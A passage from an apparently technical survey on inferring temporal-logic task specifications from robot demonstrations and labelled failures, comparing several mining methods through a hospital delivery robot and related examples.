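The claim fails when the accidental order can't be followed. If the fork is still in the dishwasher, a robot that follows the learned rule can't put down the spoon. The claim also fails for a monitor, which would raise a false alarm on four of the 71 dinner-table runs used to learn the rule.

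Extra orders can also displace real ones, because a forest can't place two unordered subtasks before a third. If the robot happened to charge its battery before every delivery, sometimes before the scan and sometimes after it, the demonstrations support "charge before deliver" as much as "scan before deliver". The model may then keep the accidental order and drop the required one.

The researchers' own air-combat results also count against the claim. The forest prior wrongly failed more missions, which the researchers suggest is because it favours long chains. When they trained the model on all the labelled missions, its formula for "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and 75% of the enemy fighters to be shot down. They explain that these events often accompanied success. A mission that kept its losses low by turning back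 would fail the formula even though it met the objective.

### How long accidents survive

Suppose a task has five subtasks that people can do in any order, and each demonstrator picks an order at random. The chance that a given pair of subtasks appears in the same order in all n demonstrations is 2^(1−n). Five subtasks form ten pairs, so the expected number of pairs that appear in a consistent order by chance is 10 × 2^(1−n).

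| Demonstrations | Expected accidental orders | Chance that a 95% habit is never broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 59 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

The second column is consistent with the simulation that had no required order, in which the true rule ranked first after ten demonstrations. But people have habits, so their demonstrations may vary less than the simulated ones, which could vary freely. Someone who picks up the fork first 95% of the time has a 0.60 probability of doing so in all ten demonstrations. The hospital would need 59 demonstrations to bring that probability below 5%.

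The same is true of the dinner table, where 67 of the 71 demonstrations put the fork before the spoon. A random sample of ten would have had a 54% chance of including none of the four exceptions, and the fork clause would then have fit every demonstration in the sample. It would also have gained a factor of 1,024 in support, because the size principle favors a habit that appears in every demonstration as much as it favors a requirement. Recording more demonstrations from the same few people doesn't help much, because each person tends to repeat their own habits.

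Tolerating some violations doesn't solve this. A real requirement that people forget in four of 71 runs produces the same record as a habit they break equally often, so a miner will either keep both or drop both, depending on how many violations it tolerates.

As recordings are added, accidental thresholds persist longer than accidental orders. TeLEx, a tool that Jha and colleagues presented in 2019, learns signal temporal logic formulas from good recordings alone. Its tightness measure favours thresholds and time limits that the recordings satisfy with little to spare. Suppose the hospital's miner sets its delivery deadline at the slowest of n recorded runs. If delivery times vary independently, the next good run is as likely as any other to be the slowest, so it misses the deadline with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 25% after three runs, 9% after ten and still 2% after 50. A margin above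 the slowest run would reduce these false alarms, but the good runs alone don't show how large it should be.

### Weighing length against restrictiveness

A miner can also drop the fixed size limit and keep a clause only if it shortens the description of the demonstrations by more than the clause's own length. Göbl (2023) does this with the minimum description length principle in *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University. The best formula minimises the total number of bits needed to write down the formula and then describe the demonstrations with its help. A stricter formula allows fewer traces, so picking out the recorded ones takes fewer bits.

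In the robot example, adding "∧ G ¬wet" to the rest of the hospital's rule lengthens the formula by 12 bits, at four bits per node. It saves one bit per step, because the demonstrations can then be encoded without recording whether the floor was wet. The three demonstrations have ten steps in total, so the clause saves only 10 bits, too few to justify adding it. A fourth demonstration of three steps raises the saving to 13 bits, which is enough. If the log records the lift, "∧ G ¬lift" is also justified at that point.

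The requirement to deliver the medicine takes many more runs to learn. Among the 42 three-step traces that satisfy the other two clauses, 35 contain a delivery anyway. Adding "∧ F deliver" therefore saves only log₂(42/35), or 0.26 bits, per run, and it takes 46 such runs to offset the 12 bits. The saving is even smaller for longer runs, because nearly every long random trace contains a delivery. A miner of this kind is slower to learn what the robot has to achieve than what it never does.

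Göbl's experiments show a similar pattern, although her scores differ from this calculation in two ways. First, they include restrictiveness once instead of once per demonstration, so additional traces affect the result only by ruling formulas out. Second, her main test on finite traces treats a trace as satisfying a formula if some infinite continuation of it would. Every finite trace therefore satisfies "eventually a", so that formula scores no better on restrictiveness than "true".

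She generated 50 traces for each of ten benchmark properties, then ranked the formulas that fit them from a pool of 5,000 random formulas and their subformulas. The best-performing score for finite traces ranked the intended formula first for five of the six properties that had to hold throughout a run. A numerical overflow spoiled the result for the sixth. The score found none of the four properties that required something to keep happening or eventually become permanent.

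A version for infinite traces did better on those. It ranked the intended formula among the top five for six of the ten properties with 50 traces, seven with 100 and all ten with 1,000. Göbl says that in some of the failures at 50 traces, the traces satisfied other, better-scoring formulas by coincidence, and that more traces would rule out most of these formulas. This was more likely for a property with four propositions, since more propositions allow more coincidences.

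Göbl concludes that her method needs less data than its predecessors, which their developers had tested on 10,000 to 50,000 traces. That comparison favors her method, because those tests don't show how few traces the older methods need, and ranking the right formula in the top five is easier than returning it as the answer. She also found that the best score depended on the target formula. In one setting, the score that worked best for strict properties could not find "eventually a" even with 1,000 traces, while a score with a stronger preference for short formulas could. To choose between them, a user would need to know roughly how strict the unknown rule is.

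All of these counts treat every possible trace as equally likely, so they can't distinguish the lift from the puddle. *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu et al., 2019) instead measures how much someone who already has expectations about the system would learn from a formula. If those expectations give a run probability P(φ) of satisfying φ, learning that φ holds provides −log₂ P(φ) bits of information.

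Suppose that robots with no rule about puddles cross one on half of their runs, and robots with no rule about lifts use one on 2% of theirs. Each dry run provides one bit of evidence for G ¬wet, and each run without a lift provides about 0.03 bits for G ¬lift. With a penalty of 12 bits per clause, the miner adopts the puddle rule after 13 demonstrations and the lift rule only after 412. The miner can therefore separate a hazard, such as puddles, from a convenience, such as lifts, using good runs alone, provided that somebody can supply the 50% and 2% rates.

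## Using what the demonstrator could have done instead

In that example, somebody had to supply the 50% and 2% rates. A miner can compute such rates itself if it has a map of the building and a model of how the robot moves. It can then compare what the demonstrator did with what else the demonstrator could have done.

Suppose a puddle covers the short corridor to the patient's room, and a nurse steers the robot the long way round. She has given up a quicker route, and G ¬wet explains why. If the only puddle is in a laundry room at the other end of the building, the robot also stays dry, but her demonstration is hardly evidence for G ¬wet, because she would probably have taken the same route without the rule. Shah and colleagues' method of counting clauses doubles the support for G ¬wet in both cases.

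### Comparison with random steering

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare two rates for each formula φ. One is s, the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ. The other is r, the share of runs that would satisfy φ if the robot chose every action at random. Their model assumes that a demonstrator satisfies φ with probability s and is otherwise as random as possible. If P₀ is the probability of a trace under random steering, then

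P(trace | φ) = P₀(trace) × s/r, if the trace satisfies φ
P(trace | φ) = P₀(trace) × (1 − s)/(1 − r), if it does not

P₀ is the same for every formula, so it cancels when the miner compares them. After n demonstrations, the support for φ relative to "true" is

(s/r)^(sn) × ((1 − s)/(1 − r))^((1 − s)n)

This expression is also large when demonstrators satisfy φ much less often than random steering would. The researchers therefore assume that demonstrators do at least as well as random steering, and exclude any formula with s below r.

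In an example with ten demonstrations and invented values of r, random steering avoids the puddle in the short corridor in 40% of runs and a distant lift in 95%.

| Formula | r (invented) | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Support relative to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬wet | 0.40 | 10 of 10 | 9,500 |
| G ¬wet | 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 246 |
| G ¬lift | 0.95 | 10 of 10 | 1.7 |

Even if the robot skids into the puddle once, the wet-floor rule, G ¬wet, has far more support than the lift ban, which no demonstration broke. Counting clauses would give each rule a factor of 1,024 after ten perfect runs. If the only puddle is in the laundry room and random steering misses it 99% of the time, ten runs that avoid it give G ¬wet a factor of only 1.1.

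This is the size principle again, except that the environment determines how much each restriction counts. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula never has less support. As with other preferences for strict formulas, a formula that only lists the demonstrations would therefore beat the intended rule if the miner could return such a list.

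In their experiment, the hypothesis space prevented this. A robot in a grid world already had the task of reaching a recharging tile without touching lava. It had to learn from five demonstrations that after touching water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. The hypothesis space contained 930 formulas, and the miner found exactly this rule in 95 seconds, after computing r for 172 of them.

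Random steering is also a poor model of a demonstrator with a goal. A robot on its way to a patient stays out of most of the building because it takes a direct route. If a randomly steered robot would often enter a side room with a puddle, ten direct trips to the patient will support G ¬wet even though the demonstrator wasn't trying to avoid the puddle. Comparing F deliver with F deliver ∧ G ¬wet solves only part of the problem, because random runs that reach the patient also wander on the way.

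A better baseline would be what people do when they have no particular rule in mind. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) tries this for arranging objects, using generated data in place of unprompted human demonstrations. A user study to check this substitute found no significant difference between the two groups it compared (p = 0.87), though that is weak evidence that no difference exists.

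The study also suggests why demonstrations are worth collecting. The researchers built their initial demonstrations from 12 formulas. For each of nine of these, at most 20% of participants included the formula when they wrote specifications directly. The specifications inferred from their demonstrations included each formula more often. Some of that advantage may be accidental, because an arrangement can satisfy a formula that the person doesn't care about.

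### Accidents and intentions

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) explains that the 2017 likelihood suits only environments without chance events, or demonstrators who fix all their actions in advance. In other cases, it predicts actions as if the demonstrator knew beforehand when the robot would slip.

Their replacement works backwards from the end of a run:

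- A finished run has value V = θ if it satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise.
- Before the end, an action has value Q, the average V over everything that might happen next.
- The value of a situation is V = ln(Σ e^Q), summed over the available actions. This is a softened version of taking the best action.
- The demonstrator chooses each action with probability e^(Q − V).

At θ = 0 the modelled demonstrator acts at random, and as θ grows its choices approach the best available. The program sets θ so that the modelled demonstrator satisfies φ as often as the real one did. It then multiplies the probabilities of the actions and outcomes in the demonstrations, so every decision contributes evidence.

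The test used the same kind of grid task. In six demonstrations, the robot tried to follow three rules: recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet. It failed in one because it kept slipping.

| Candidate rule | Log-likelihood relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| recharge, avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 27 |
| recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| recharge | 5 |
| recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
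| true | 0 |
| avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava | −22 |

The full task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, a factor of about 160,000, despite the failed run. The evidence for a clause also depends on the other clauses. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to the pair in the second row raises the score from 15 to 27. All eight candidates are built only from the three true clauses, so the test shows that the model can avoid dropping a true clause, but not whether it can reject a spurious one.

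In another test, the only demonstration was a run in which wind kept the robot from completing its task. The new model gave the intended task more than three times the likelihood of either of its clauses alone, while the 2017 model ranked the intended task last. A miner that treats every demonstration as a good example could not return the intended task, because the run violates it.

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) had already separated what happened from what the demonstrator was trying to do. In one of their domains, the demonstrator chose the action "try" at every step, although it reaches a good state only 1% of the time. When they scored formulas by the states the demonstrator reached, "always false" scored better than the correct formula, "always good", in 18 of 20 searches. When they scored formulas by the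 chosen actions instead, all 20 searches found "always good".

### Short formulas without bad examples

With this kind of evidence, a miner can prefer short formulas even if it has only demonstrations. The formula "true" still fits every run, but it doesn't explain why the nurse took the longer route.

Kasenberg and Scheutz measure how badly a run violates a formula by the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. A formula scores well if the demonstrations violate it much less than random behaviour does. The formula "true" scores zero because no run violates it. They keep every formula that no other formula in the search beats on both score and size, rather than fixing how much one counts against the other.

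Their second domain is a vacuum cleaner in a dirty room. The demonstrator followed a five-node formula, G((X vacuum) U clean), which requires vacuuming until the room is clean. None of the 20 searches returned this formula under either way of scoring. All of them returned G clean and G F clean, which have two and three nodes. The researchers argue that these describe the behaviour better because they are simpler and produce identical runs.

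In that room they do, because vacuuming is the only way to clean it. If a human cleaner also worked there, a robot following G F clean could leave the work to them. The short formula omits the instruction to vacuum because the demonstrator would have vacuumed anyway.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, do set an exchange rate. Their method, DISS, looks for a small finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. The probability of a task φ is proportional to

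e^−(size(φ) + w × surprise(φ))

Size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton. Surprise is −ln P(demonstrations | φ), calculated with the 2019 model. The weight w was 1 in the experiments, so an extra bit makes a task e times less probable unless the bit makes the demonstrations less surprising. Göbl's similar trade-off did not account for what the demonstrator could have done.

DISS uses surprise to create labels. In one example, a robot slips onto a water tile and then detours to a drying tile. If its task were only to recharge and avoid lava, it could have gone straight to the recharging tile. DISS therefore labels the direct route unacceptable and looks for small automata that agree with its labels. The label is a guess, since nobody has judged the direct route, and DISS can withdraw it if it leads to improbable tasks.

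Given the rules about lava and recharging and one unfinished demonstration, DISS needed fewer than six attempts to find a probable task that included the drying rule. It also found the drying rule when given two demonstrations and neither of the other rules. But the researchers had removed blank tiles from the labelled runs and merged repeated colours, so that DISS would favour automata that don't count. This helps DISS learn the drying rule, but would prevent it from learning a deadline such as "deliver within five steps".

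### When the demonstrator is minimising a cost

None of these likelihoods accounts for distance, so a direct trip can look like deliberate avoidance of everything off the route. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, instead assumes that the demonstrator minimises a quantity such as path length while satisfying the formula. Their miner also has to find where each proposition is true. In the hospital example, it would have to locate the wet patch as well as learn that it must be avoided.

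It locates regions with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for whether a small change could improve a solution. For a cost c and a single constraint g ≤ 0, they include

∇c + λ∇g = 0, λ ≥ 0, λ × g = 0

The multiplier λ measures how much distance the route would save if the constraint were loosened slightly. The last condition allows λ to be positive only where the route touches the edge of the forbidden region. Where a shortest route bends, cutting the corner would save distance, so λ must be positive and an edge must pass through the bend. On a straight stretch λ is zero, and the wet patch could be anywhere the route doesn't cross. A solver looks for regions that meet these conditions on every demonstration, and can relax the conditions if the demonstrations aren't quite optimal.

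These conditions can't determine the formula, because "true" and other weak formulas may still fit. To find the formula, Chou and colleagues use a loop:

1. Propose a formula and regions that fit the demonstrations.
2. Look for a run that satisfies the proposal and costs less than C/(1 + δ), where C is the demonstration's cost and δ is the largest fraction by which the demonstrator may exceed the lowest possible cost.
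3. If there is one, label it unacceptable and go back to step 1. The real rule must forbid it, because otherwise the demonstrator would have exceeded that limit.

Under mild assumptions, the method provably returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. An argument about cost justifies treating each of these traces as bad, unlike the ones the language-minimal miner generated.

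Suppose the hospital robot takes 60 seconds to scan and deliver, including 10 seconds for the scan. The miner rejects "True" because it would let the robot stay in its dock and spend no time at all. F deliver allows a 50-second run without a scan. If δ is 10%, the cut-off is 54.5 seconds, so the miner labels this run unacceptable and rejects F deliver. If δ is 25%, the cut-off falls to 48 seconds and F deliver survives. With a large allowance for clumsy demonstrators, the miner therefore drops requirements that take little time to follow, however important they are.

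The order of scanning and delivering is harder to learn. If both orders take 60 seconds, F deliver ∧ F scan already explains the run, so the miner doesn't go on to the longer formula that requires the scan first. Chou and colleagues give a similar example in which the demonstrator must visit two regions in a fixed order. From one starting point, the required order is also the shorter one, so the run doesn't reveal the rule. A second run reveals it because it starts where the opposite order would have been shorter.

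To reduce the number of proposals, the miner can also enforce what the researchers call spec-optimality. Roughly, if visiting or avoiding a region made the demonstration less efficient, the formula must require that visit or detour. This rules out "visit region 1 or region 2" when the demonstrator visited both and visiting only one would have been more efficient.

They report that the method learned multi-stage tasks for a simulated robot arm, a simulated quadrotor and a physical arm, and outperformed other methods that learn from good examples alone. For robots with complicated dynamics, however, their fast planner can miss a more efficient run, so the method may keep a formula that is too weak.

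### Wrong costs and wrong maps

If the miner uses the wrong cost function, it can infer a rule from what is only a preference. Suppose the direct route to a patient is 20 metres long, including 5 metres of carpet, and the route around the carpet is 24 metres. The robot moves at a third of its usual speed on carpet, so the direct route takes as long as 30 metres of hard floor, and a nurse who wants to save time steers it around the carpet.

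With δ at 10%, a miner that considers only distance sets the cut-off at 21.8 metres. The 20-metre route is below the cut-off, so the miner labels it unacceptable and may learn G ¬carpet. A robot following that formula would not cross a harmless carpet to reach the patient, even if the way around were blocked.

The miner can also make the opposite mistake and omit a constraint. If its cost function heavily penalizes wet floor, the nurse's detour around a puddle is already the optimal route. G ¬wet is then not needed to explain the detour, so a preference for short formulas leaves it out.

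Chou and colleagues extend their method to unknown costs by trying candidate costs one at a time, although the search may never finish. But the nurse's detour fits both "distance matters and carpet is forbidden" and "time matters and carpet is slow". A longer detour would distinguish between these explanations. If the way around the carpet were 60 metres, she would drive across it, contradicting G ¬carpet, though she would still drive 60 metres to avoid a puddle.

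An error in the map has the same effect as an error in the cost. If a parked bed blocked the short corridor and the miner's map doesn't show it, the detour looks like evidence of a rule against using that corridor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a subtler problem that arises when two actions have exactly the same effect. DISS can then treat the action the demonstrator didn't choose as a rejected alternative, and label a run unacceptable even though it is equivalent to the demonstration. To avoid this, they treat actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

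The demonstrator must also be reasonably competent, since a nurse who gets lost takes detours too. With many demonstrations, a miner can estimate how often people succeed. DISS had only one or two, so the researchers fixed the demonstrator's rationality in advance. Assuming a success rate of about 80% gave nearly identical results.

### Constraints that never bind

A constraint binds when it changes what the demonstrator does. Demonstrations provide no evidence for a constraint that never binds, even if the learner has the correct cost and map. In the 2017 model, a formula that random steering always satisfies has r = 1 and gains no support from any number of runs. In the method of Chou and colleagues, the constraint's multiplier stays at zero, and no lower-cost run exists to reject the weaker formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations: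 if the workspace contains no lava, behaviour there cannot show that the task forbids it.

Even in a building with no puddles, clause counting would learn G ¬wet along with the lift ban. A miner that accounts for alternatives avoids the lift ban but also misses the rule about wet floor. The omission is harmless in that building because the formulas with and without the rule accept the same possible runs. It becomes dangerous if the hospital moves the robot to a building with a leaking roof.

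The hospital can choose to record runs where following the rule changes the route. With the invented rates from earlier, a run that detours to avoid the puddle in the short corridor multiplies the support for G ¬wet by 2.5, while a run in the building with the laundry-room puddle multiplies it by only 1.01. It would take about 91 runs in that building to raise the support as much as one detour does.

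## Negative examples: which ones restore a missing constraint

The hospital can write down a run that goes through a puddle and label it unacceptable, without having to find a route with a puddle in the way. That one negative example rules out every formula that permits the run, including "true".

But the label doesn't show which clauses a bad run broke. A run is good only if it satisfies all three clauses of the hospital's rule, so a bad run could have broken any of seven combinations of them. A miner that prefers simple formulas will look for a single explanation that covers as many bad runs as possible, which may not be the one the hospital has in mind.

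### Which clause a bad run restores

*Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2021) presents NegDis, a miner for business processes. NegDis fills in templates from Declare, a standard library of LTLf constraints. For each bad trace, it lists the constraints that accept every good trace and reject the bad one. It then picks a set containing at least one constraint from every list, and the user decides whether to favour the simplest, most general or most specific set.

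The table shows the first step applied to the hospital robot, using the shapes G ¬a, F a and ¬a U b. The good traces are the three demonstrations.

| Bad run | Constraints that fit the demonstrations and reject this run |
|---|---|
| {scan}; {wet}; ∅ | F deliver, G ¬wet, ¬wet U deliver |
| {scan} | F deliver, ¬wet U deliver |
| {deliver}; {scan} | ¬deliver U scan |
| {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} | G ¬wet, ¬wet U deliver |
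| {scan}; {deliver}; {wet} | G ¬wet |

Suppose the hospital has thirty recordings like the one in the first row, in which the robot skids on a puddle and shuts down before delivering. F deliver and G ¬wet each reject all thirty. The simplest set contains only one of these formulas, so the miner drops the other, along with the scanning rule.

The next three rows are witnesses, one for each clause, so the miner can't simply delete a clause. But it can also replace clauses. ¬wet U deliver rejects both {scan} and {scan}; {wet}; {deliver}, so the simplest set for the three witnesses is

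(¬deliver U scan) ∧ (¬wet U deliver)

This formula requires the robot to stay dry only until it delivers, so it may drive through any puddle on the way back. More good runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run the hospital accepts also satisfies this formula.

The run in the last row, {scan}; {deliver}; {wet}, does expose the missing constraint. If the hospital labels this run as bad instead of the one with the earlier puddle, only G ¬wet can reject it, so the miner has to return the intended rule or an equivalent. The puddle's position matters because a bad run forces a constraint into the answer only if no other available constraint that fits the good runs would also reject it.

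That condition depends on which formulas the miner can build. A miner that combines operators freely and prefers short formulas can build G F deliver, which requires the run to end on a delivery. This formula has only three nodes, and it agrees with all six labels for the same three demonstrations and the three bad runs that worked above ({scan}, {deliver}; {scan}, and {scan}; {deliver}; {wet}).

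ten Cate and colleagues give a tiny example of the same dependence. The rule is p ∧ X p, the good trace is {p}; {p}, and the two bad traces, ∅; {p} and {p}; ∅, each break one half of the rule. If formulas may use only X and ∧, these three labels rule out everything that isn't equivalent to the intended rule. Once the miner may also use ∨, the formula (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits as well, since q never occurs in the examples.

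The order of the search also matters. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents GR1Mine, which searches a restricted class of LTL formulas that is convenient for building controllers. GR1Mine first tries specifications with one literal per component, varying the number of components, and allows two literals in a component only if none of these works. It returns the first specification that separates the good traces from the bad. "Wet floor only while an alarm is sounding" needs two literals in one component, so GR1Mine can reach it only if none of the single-literal specifications it tries separates the labelled traces.

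Chesani and colleagues tested NegDis on an artificial log of loan applications, generated from a model whose constraints they knew. It had 64,000 good traces and two batches of bad ones, each built to break one chosen constraint:

- In 25,600 traces, the bank assessed the applicant's eligibility without first assessing the risk of the loan. NegDis returned exactly the constraint that these traces broke.
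- In 10,240 traces, the bank either sent an acceptance pack and also received negative feedback, or did neither, although the model requires exactly one of the two. NegDis returned a constraint of a different type, which the researchers describe as logically consistent with the original.

The first result does recover a missing constraint, but only one. The model also required the bank to appraise the property before assessing the risk, for example, but no bad trace in the first batch was built to break that rule, so a minimal separator did not need to include it. NegDis can start from constraints that the user already trusts, which would avoid some of these omissions. For comparison, the researchers ran Declare Miner, which uses only good traces and keeps every constraint that fits them. It returned 514 constraints, which also separated the good traces from the bad, but someone would have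 to work out which ones matter to the bank.

### How much support a labelled failure gives

A Bayesian miner doesn't have to pick a single explanation, but it does need a probability for a bad trace under each formula. Shah and colleagues extend their method of counting clauses to provide one. Only one of the 2^N possible outcomes for N clauses satisfies the whole formula, so the other 2^N − 1 are ways to fail. A formula that correctly rejects a bad trace gets the weight

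2^N / (2^N − 1)

For a formula with three clauses this is 8/7, and for one with six it is 64/63. A bad trace that both formulas reject favours the shorter one by a factor of 1.125, while a good trace that both accept favours the longer one by a factor of 8. Cancelling one good trace would therefore take 18 such bad ones.

A bad trace has far more effect on a formula that accepts it. Shah and colleagues penalise such a formula with the same constant ε as in the dinner-table study. Their air-combat study has 26 possible clauses, so if ε is a penalty on the log-likelihood, as they probably intended, accepting one labelled failure there divides a formula's likelihood by 2^104.

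Bad traces help almost entirely by ruling out formulas that are too permissive. They can restore a missing constraint but are nearly useless against a spurious one, because adding a clause to a formula never makes it accept a trace it used to reject. Removing a spurious clause requires a good trace that violates it.

### The air-combat exercises

The study used 24 simulated missions, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each mission had achieved three objectives: winning control of the air, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The researchers trained each model on 18 missions and tested it on the other six, rotating until every mission had been in a test set.

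The table gives weighted F1 scores. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the cases with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label. The weighted version averages the scores for "achieved" and "failed", weighting each by how common its label is.

| Model | Control of the air | Target destroyed | Losses within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned formula, sets-of-chains prior | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
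| Learned formula, forest prior | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The LSTM tended to predict whichever outcome was more common in training, so its scores were roughly those of a constant guess. The formulas clearly scored higher than the LSTM, but they did not beat the transformer on the first two objectives, and their lead on the third was about the size of a difference of one mission out of 24. The paper's conclusion, that the model agreed with the expert more than supervised learning techniques did, holds for the LSTM but not for the transformer.

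Formulas learned from successes alone scored 0.44, 0.66 and 0.60, lower on every objective than those learned with labelled failures as well. But the researchers tested the success-only formulas on all the failed missions and only a fifth of the successful ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Formulas trained on all 24 missions scored 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959 on those same missions, which shows how well the template can describe the expert's labels rather than how well it would predict new ones.

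The formulas trained on all the missions kept clauses that the objectives don't need. The formula for the second objective required the friendly side to shoot down every enemy aircraft, which the researchers call seemingly unnecessary. The formula for the third objective has six clauses, including extra conditions on weapons and enemy losses, when one clause would be enough.

The likelihood explains why the failures didn't remove the other five clauses. A failed mission that both formulas reject favours the one-clause formula by a factor of 1.97. A successful mission that satisfies all six clauses favours the six-clause formula by a factor of 32, so it takes more than five failures to offset one success. Under the prior, most clauses are expected to be present, which also favours the longer formula.

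### Where bad traces come from

Real failures are the most obvious source of negative examples, but they are dangerous in some systems and can take a long time to collect. If one run in 1,000 breaks only the wet-floor clause, the hospital needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of recording one. Real failures also tend to involve several problems at once, like the robot that skids and then shuts down, and to repeat the same few accidents.

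Random traces are easy to generate and have the opposite bias. Suppose a program writes 16-step traces for the robot by tossing a coin for each proposition at each step. Only one trace in 65,536 is dry throughout. In a sample of 100 bad traces, there is a better than 99.9% chance that every trace includes a wet step. G ¬wet then fits all the labels with two nodes, so a miner that prefers short formulas drops both the delivery and the scan. A random trace that breaks only the delivery clause turns up about once in four billion attempts. The miner can learn about deliveries from stuck robots and about puddles from random traces, but neither source alone is enough for it to learn the whole rule.

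Most benchmarks generate traces from a known formula. The general-purpose script of Bathie and colleagues converts the formula into an automaton, then samples runs that the automaton accepts and runs that it rejects. Their traces have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and their samples contain 5, 20 or 100 traces of a kind. This is a sensible way to compare the speed of different tools. As evidence that a miner can recover what a person wants, it is too kind in several respects:

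- Some formula in the language is guaranteed to be exactly right, and the log records every proposition it mentions.
- No label is wrong.
- Bad traces are as easy to get as good ones, including bad traces that no real robot would ever produce.
- The good traces come from an automaton, which has no habits. The fork doesn't go down before the spoon in 67 runs out of 71 unless the formula requires it.

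Chesani and colleagues similarly note that real logs may lack two properties of their artificial log: its bad traces differ from the good ones in specific constraints, and its good traces cover all the cases that can occur.

Near misses, which differ from a good run in only a few entries, give the most information per label but make the search harder. One of Bathie and colleagues' benchmark families has a single good trace and many bad ones made by changing a few of its entries. Bolt solved 304 of these 500 tasks and Scarlet solved 3, whereas on the 81 tasks based on common short formulas, Bolt solved all 81 and Scarlet solved 74. However, the benchmark labels every altered trace as bad without anyone judging whether the change matters, which pushes the miner towards describing the one good trace. A near miss is useful to the hospital only if a person has reviewed it and agrees that the change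 makes the run unacceptable.

Creating near misses need not be dangerous. The staff can take a recorded run, mark one step as wet and label the result as a negative example, without driving the robot through a puddle. But someone has to think of the fault first, so a requirement that nobody thinks to violate stays missing from the learned specification.

### Separating the runs for the wrong reason

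Suppose the hospital decides to stage its failures after all, and the engineer has the robot sound its horn at the start of each one to warn people nearby. If the log records the horn, the one-node formula ¬horn, which requires silence at the first step, accepts every demonstration and rejects every staged failure. All the labels are correct, but the formula places no restriction on what the robot does after the first step.

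This can happen whenever the bad runs share something besides the fault. In a small example from Chesani and colleagues, the good trace is b, a, c and the bad one is a, b. Both "c must occur" and "the trace must start with b" separate them. The two constraints classify other traces differently, such as b alone, and the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. NegDis selects "c must occur" under its simplicity criterion, because that constraint has fewer logical consequences.

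In one of their real datasets, even the labels had little to do with acceptability. They took records of sepsis patients from a Dutch hospital and labelled the shorter cases as positive. The cut-off was the mean duration (about 28 days) in one version and the median (about 5 days) in another, so a ten-day case is positive in the first and negative in the second. A formula that separates such cases might describe how ill the patients were, which is useful to know but isn't a rule for the hospital to enforce.

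The best protection is to match the good and bad runs. If the hospital also records a good run that starts with the horn, ¬horn no longer fits. A near miss made by editing one entry of a good run protects even better, because the two runs differ only in that entry and any formula that separates them must depend on it. With the tool of Zhang and colleagues, the user could also require the formula to mention wet.

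Mistaken labels cause two kinds of damage. Suppose a nurse marks {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ as bad, perhaps by mistake or because the robot went to the wrong patient, which the log doesn't record. The intended rule accepts that run, so it no longer fits the labels. Given only the three demonstrations and this label, the shortest fitting formula is X ¬deliver, which forbids delivering at the second step. If she instead marks {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} as good, an exact miner can never return G ¬wet, however many puddle runs the hospital rejects afterwards. A miner that tolerates some wrong labels avoids both outcomes, but it may drop clauses that are rarely broken.

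### Labelling the fault instead of the run

One way around the ambiguity of a bad label is to apply it to a whole family of runs. ten Cate and colleagues propose schematic examples, which are patterns that stand for many traces at once. An asterisk means "any number of steps", and a formula fits a bad pattern only if it rejects every trace the pattern covers. Three bad patterns cover everything the hospital objects to:

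- (¬deliver)*: no step has a delivery.
- true* · wet · true*: some step is wet, whatever happens before and after it.
- (¬scan)* · (deliver ∧ ¬scan) · true*: a delivery comes before any scan.

Two good patterns cover all the acceptable runs, one for runs where the first scan comes before the delivery and one for runs where both happen at the same step. Every possible trace then has a label, so these five patterns determine the rule even for a miner with no restrictions, which no finite set of ordinary traces could do.

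ten Cate and colleagues prove that a finite set of patterns is enough for every formula in a fragment built from "at some later step", ∧ and ∨. They believe that it isn't enough for LTLf as a whole, but haven't proved it. The practical objection is that a person who can write "(¬scan)* · (deliver ∧ ¬scan) · true*" has more or less written the clause already. The method might suit someone who can sketch a forbidden situation more easily than write a formula, though the paper doesn't test this on users.

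### When no label can help

A miner uses labels only to choose among the formulas it can return. The scheduler logs of Ho and colleagues differ only in timing, so labels can't help an LTL miner separate them.

Labels can at least reveal the problem, and for some miners the check is quick. Bathie and colleagues study a miner that combines a fixed stock of formulas using ∧ and ∨. They prove that some combination fits every label exactly when, for each pair of a good and a bad trace, some formula in the stock accepts the good one and rejects the bad one. When the search fails, the program can therefore show the user a pair of traces that it can't separate. If the nurse can tell the two apart, the difference is a strong hint about which proposition or operator is missing.

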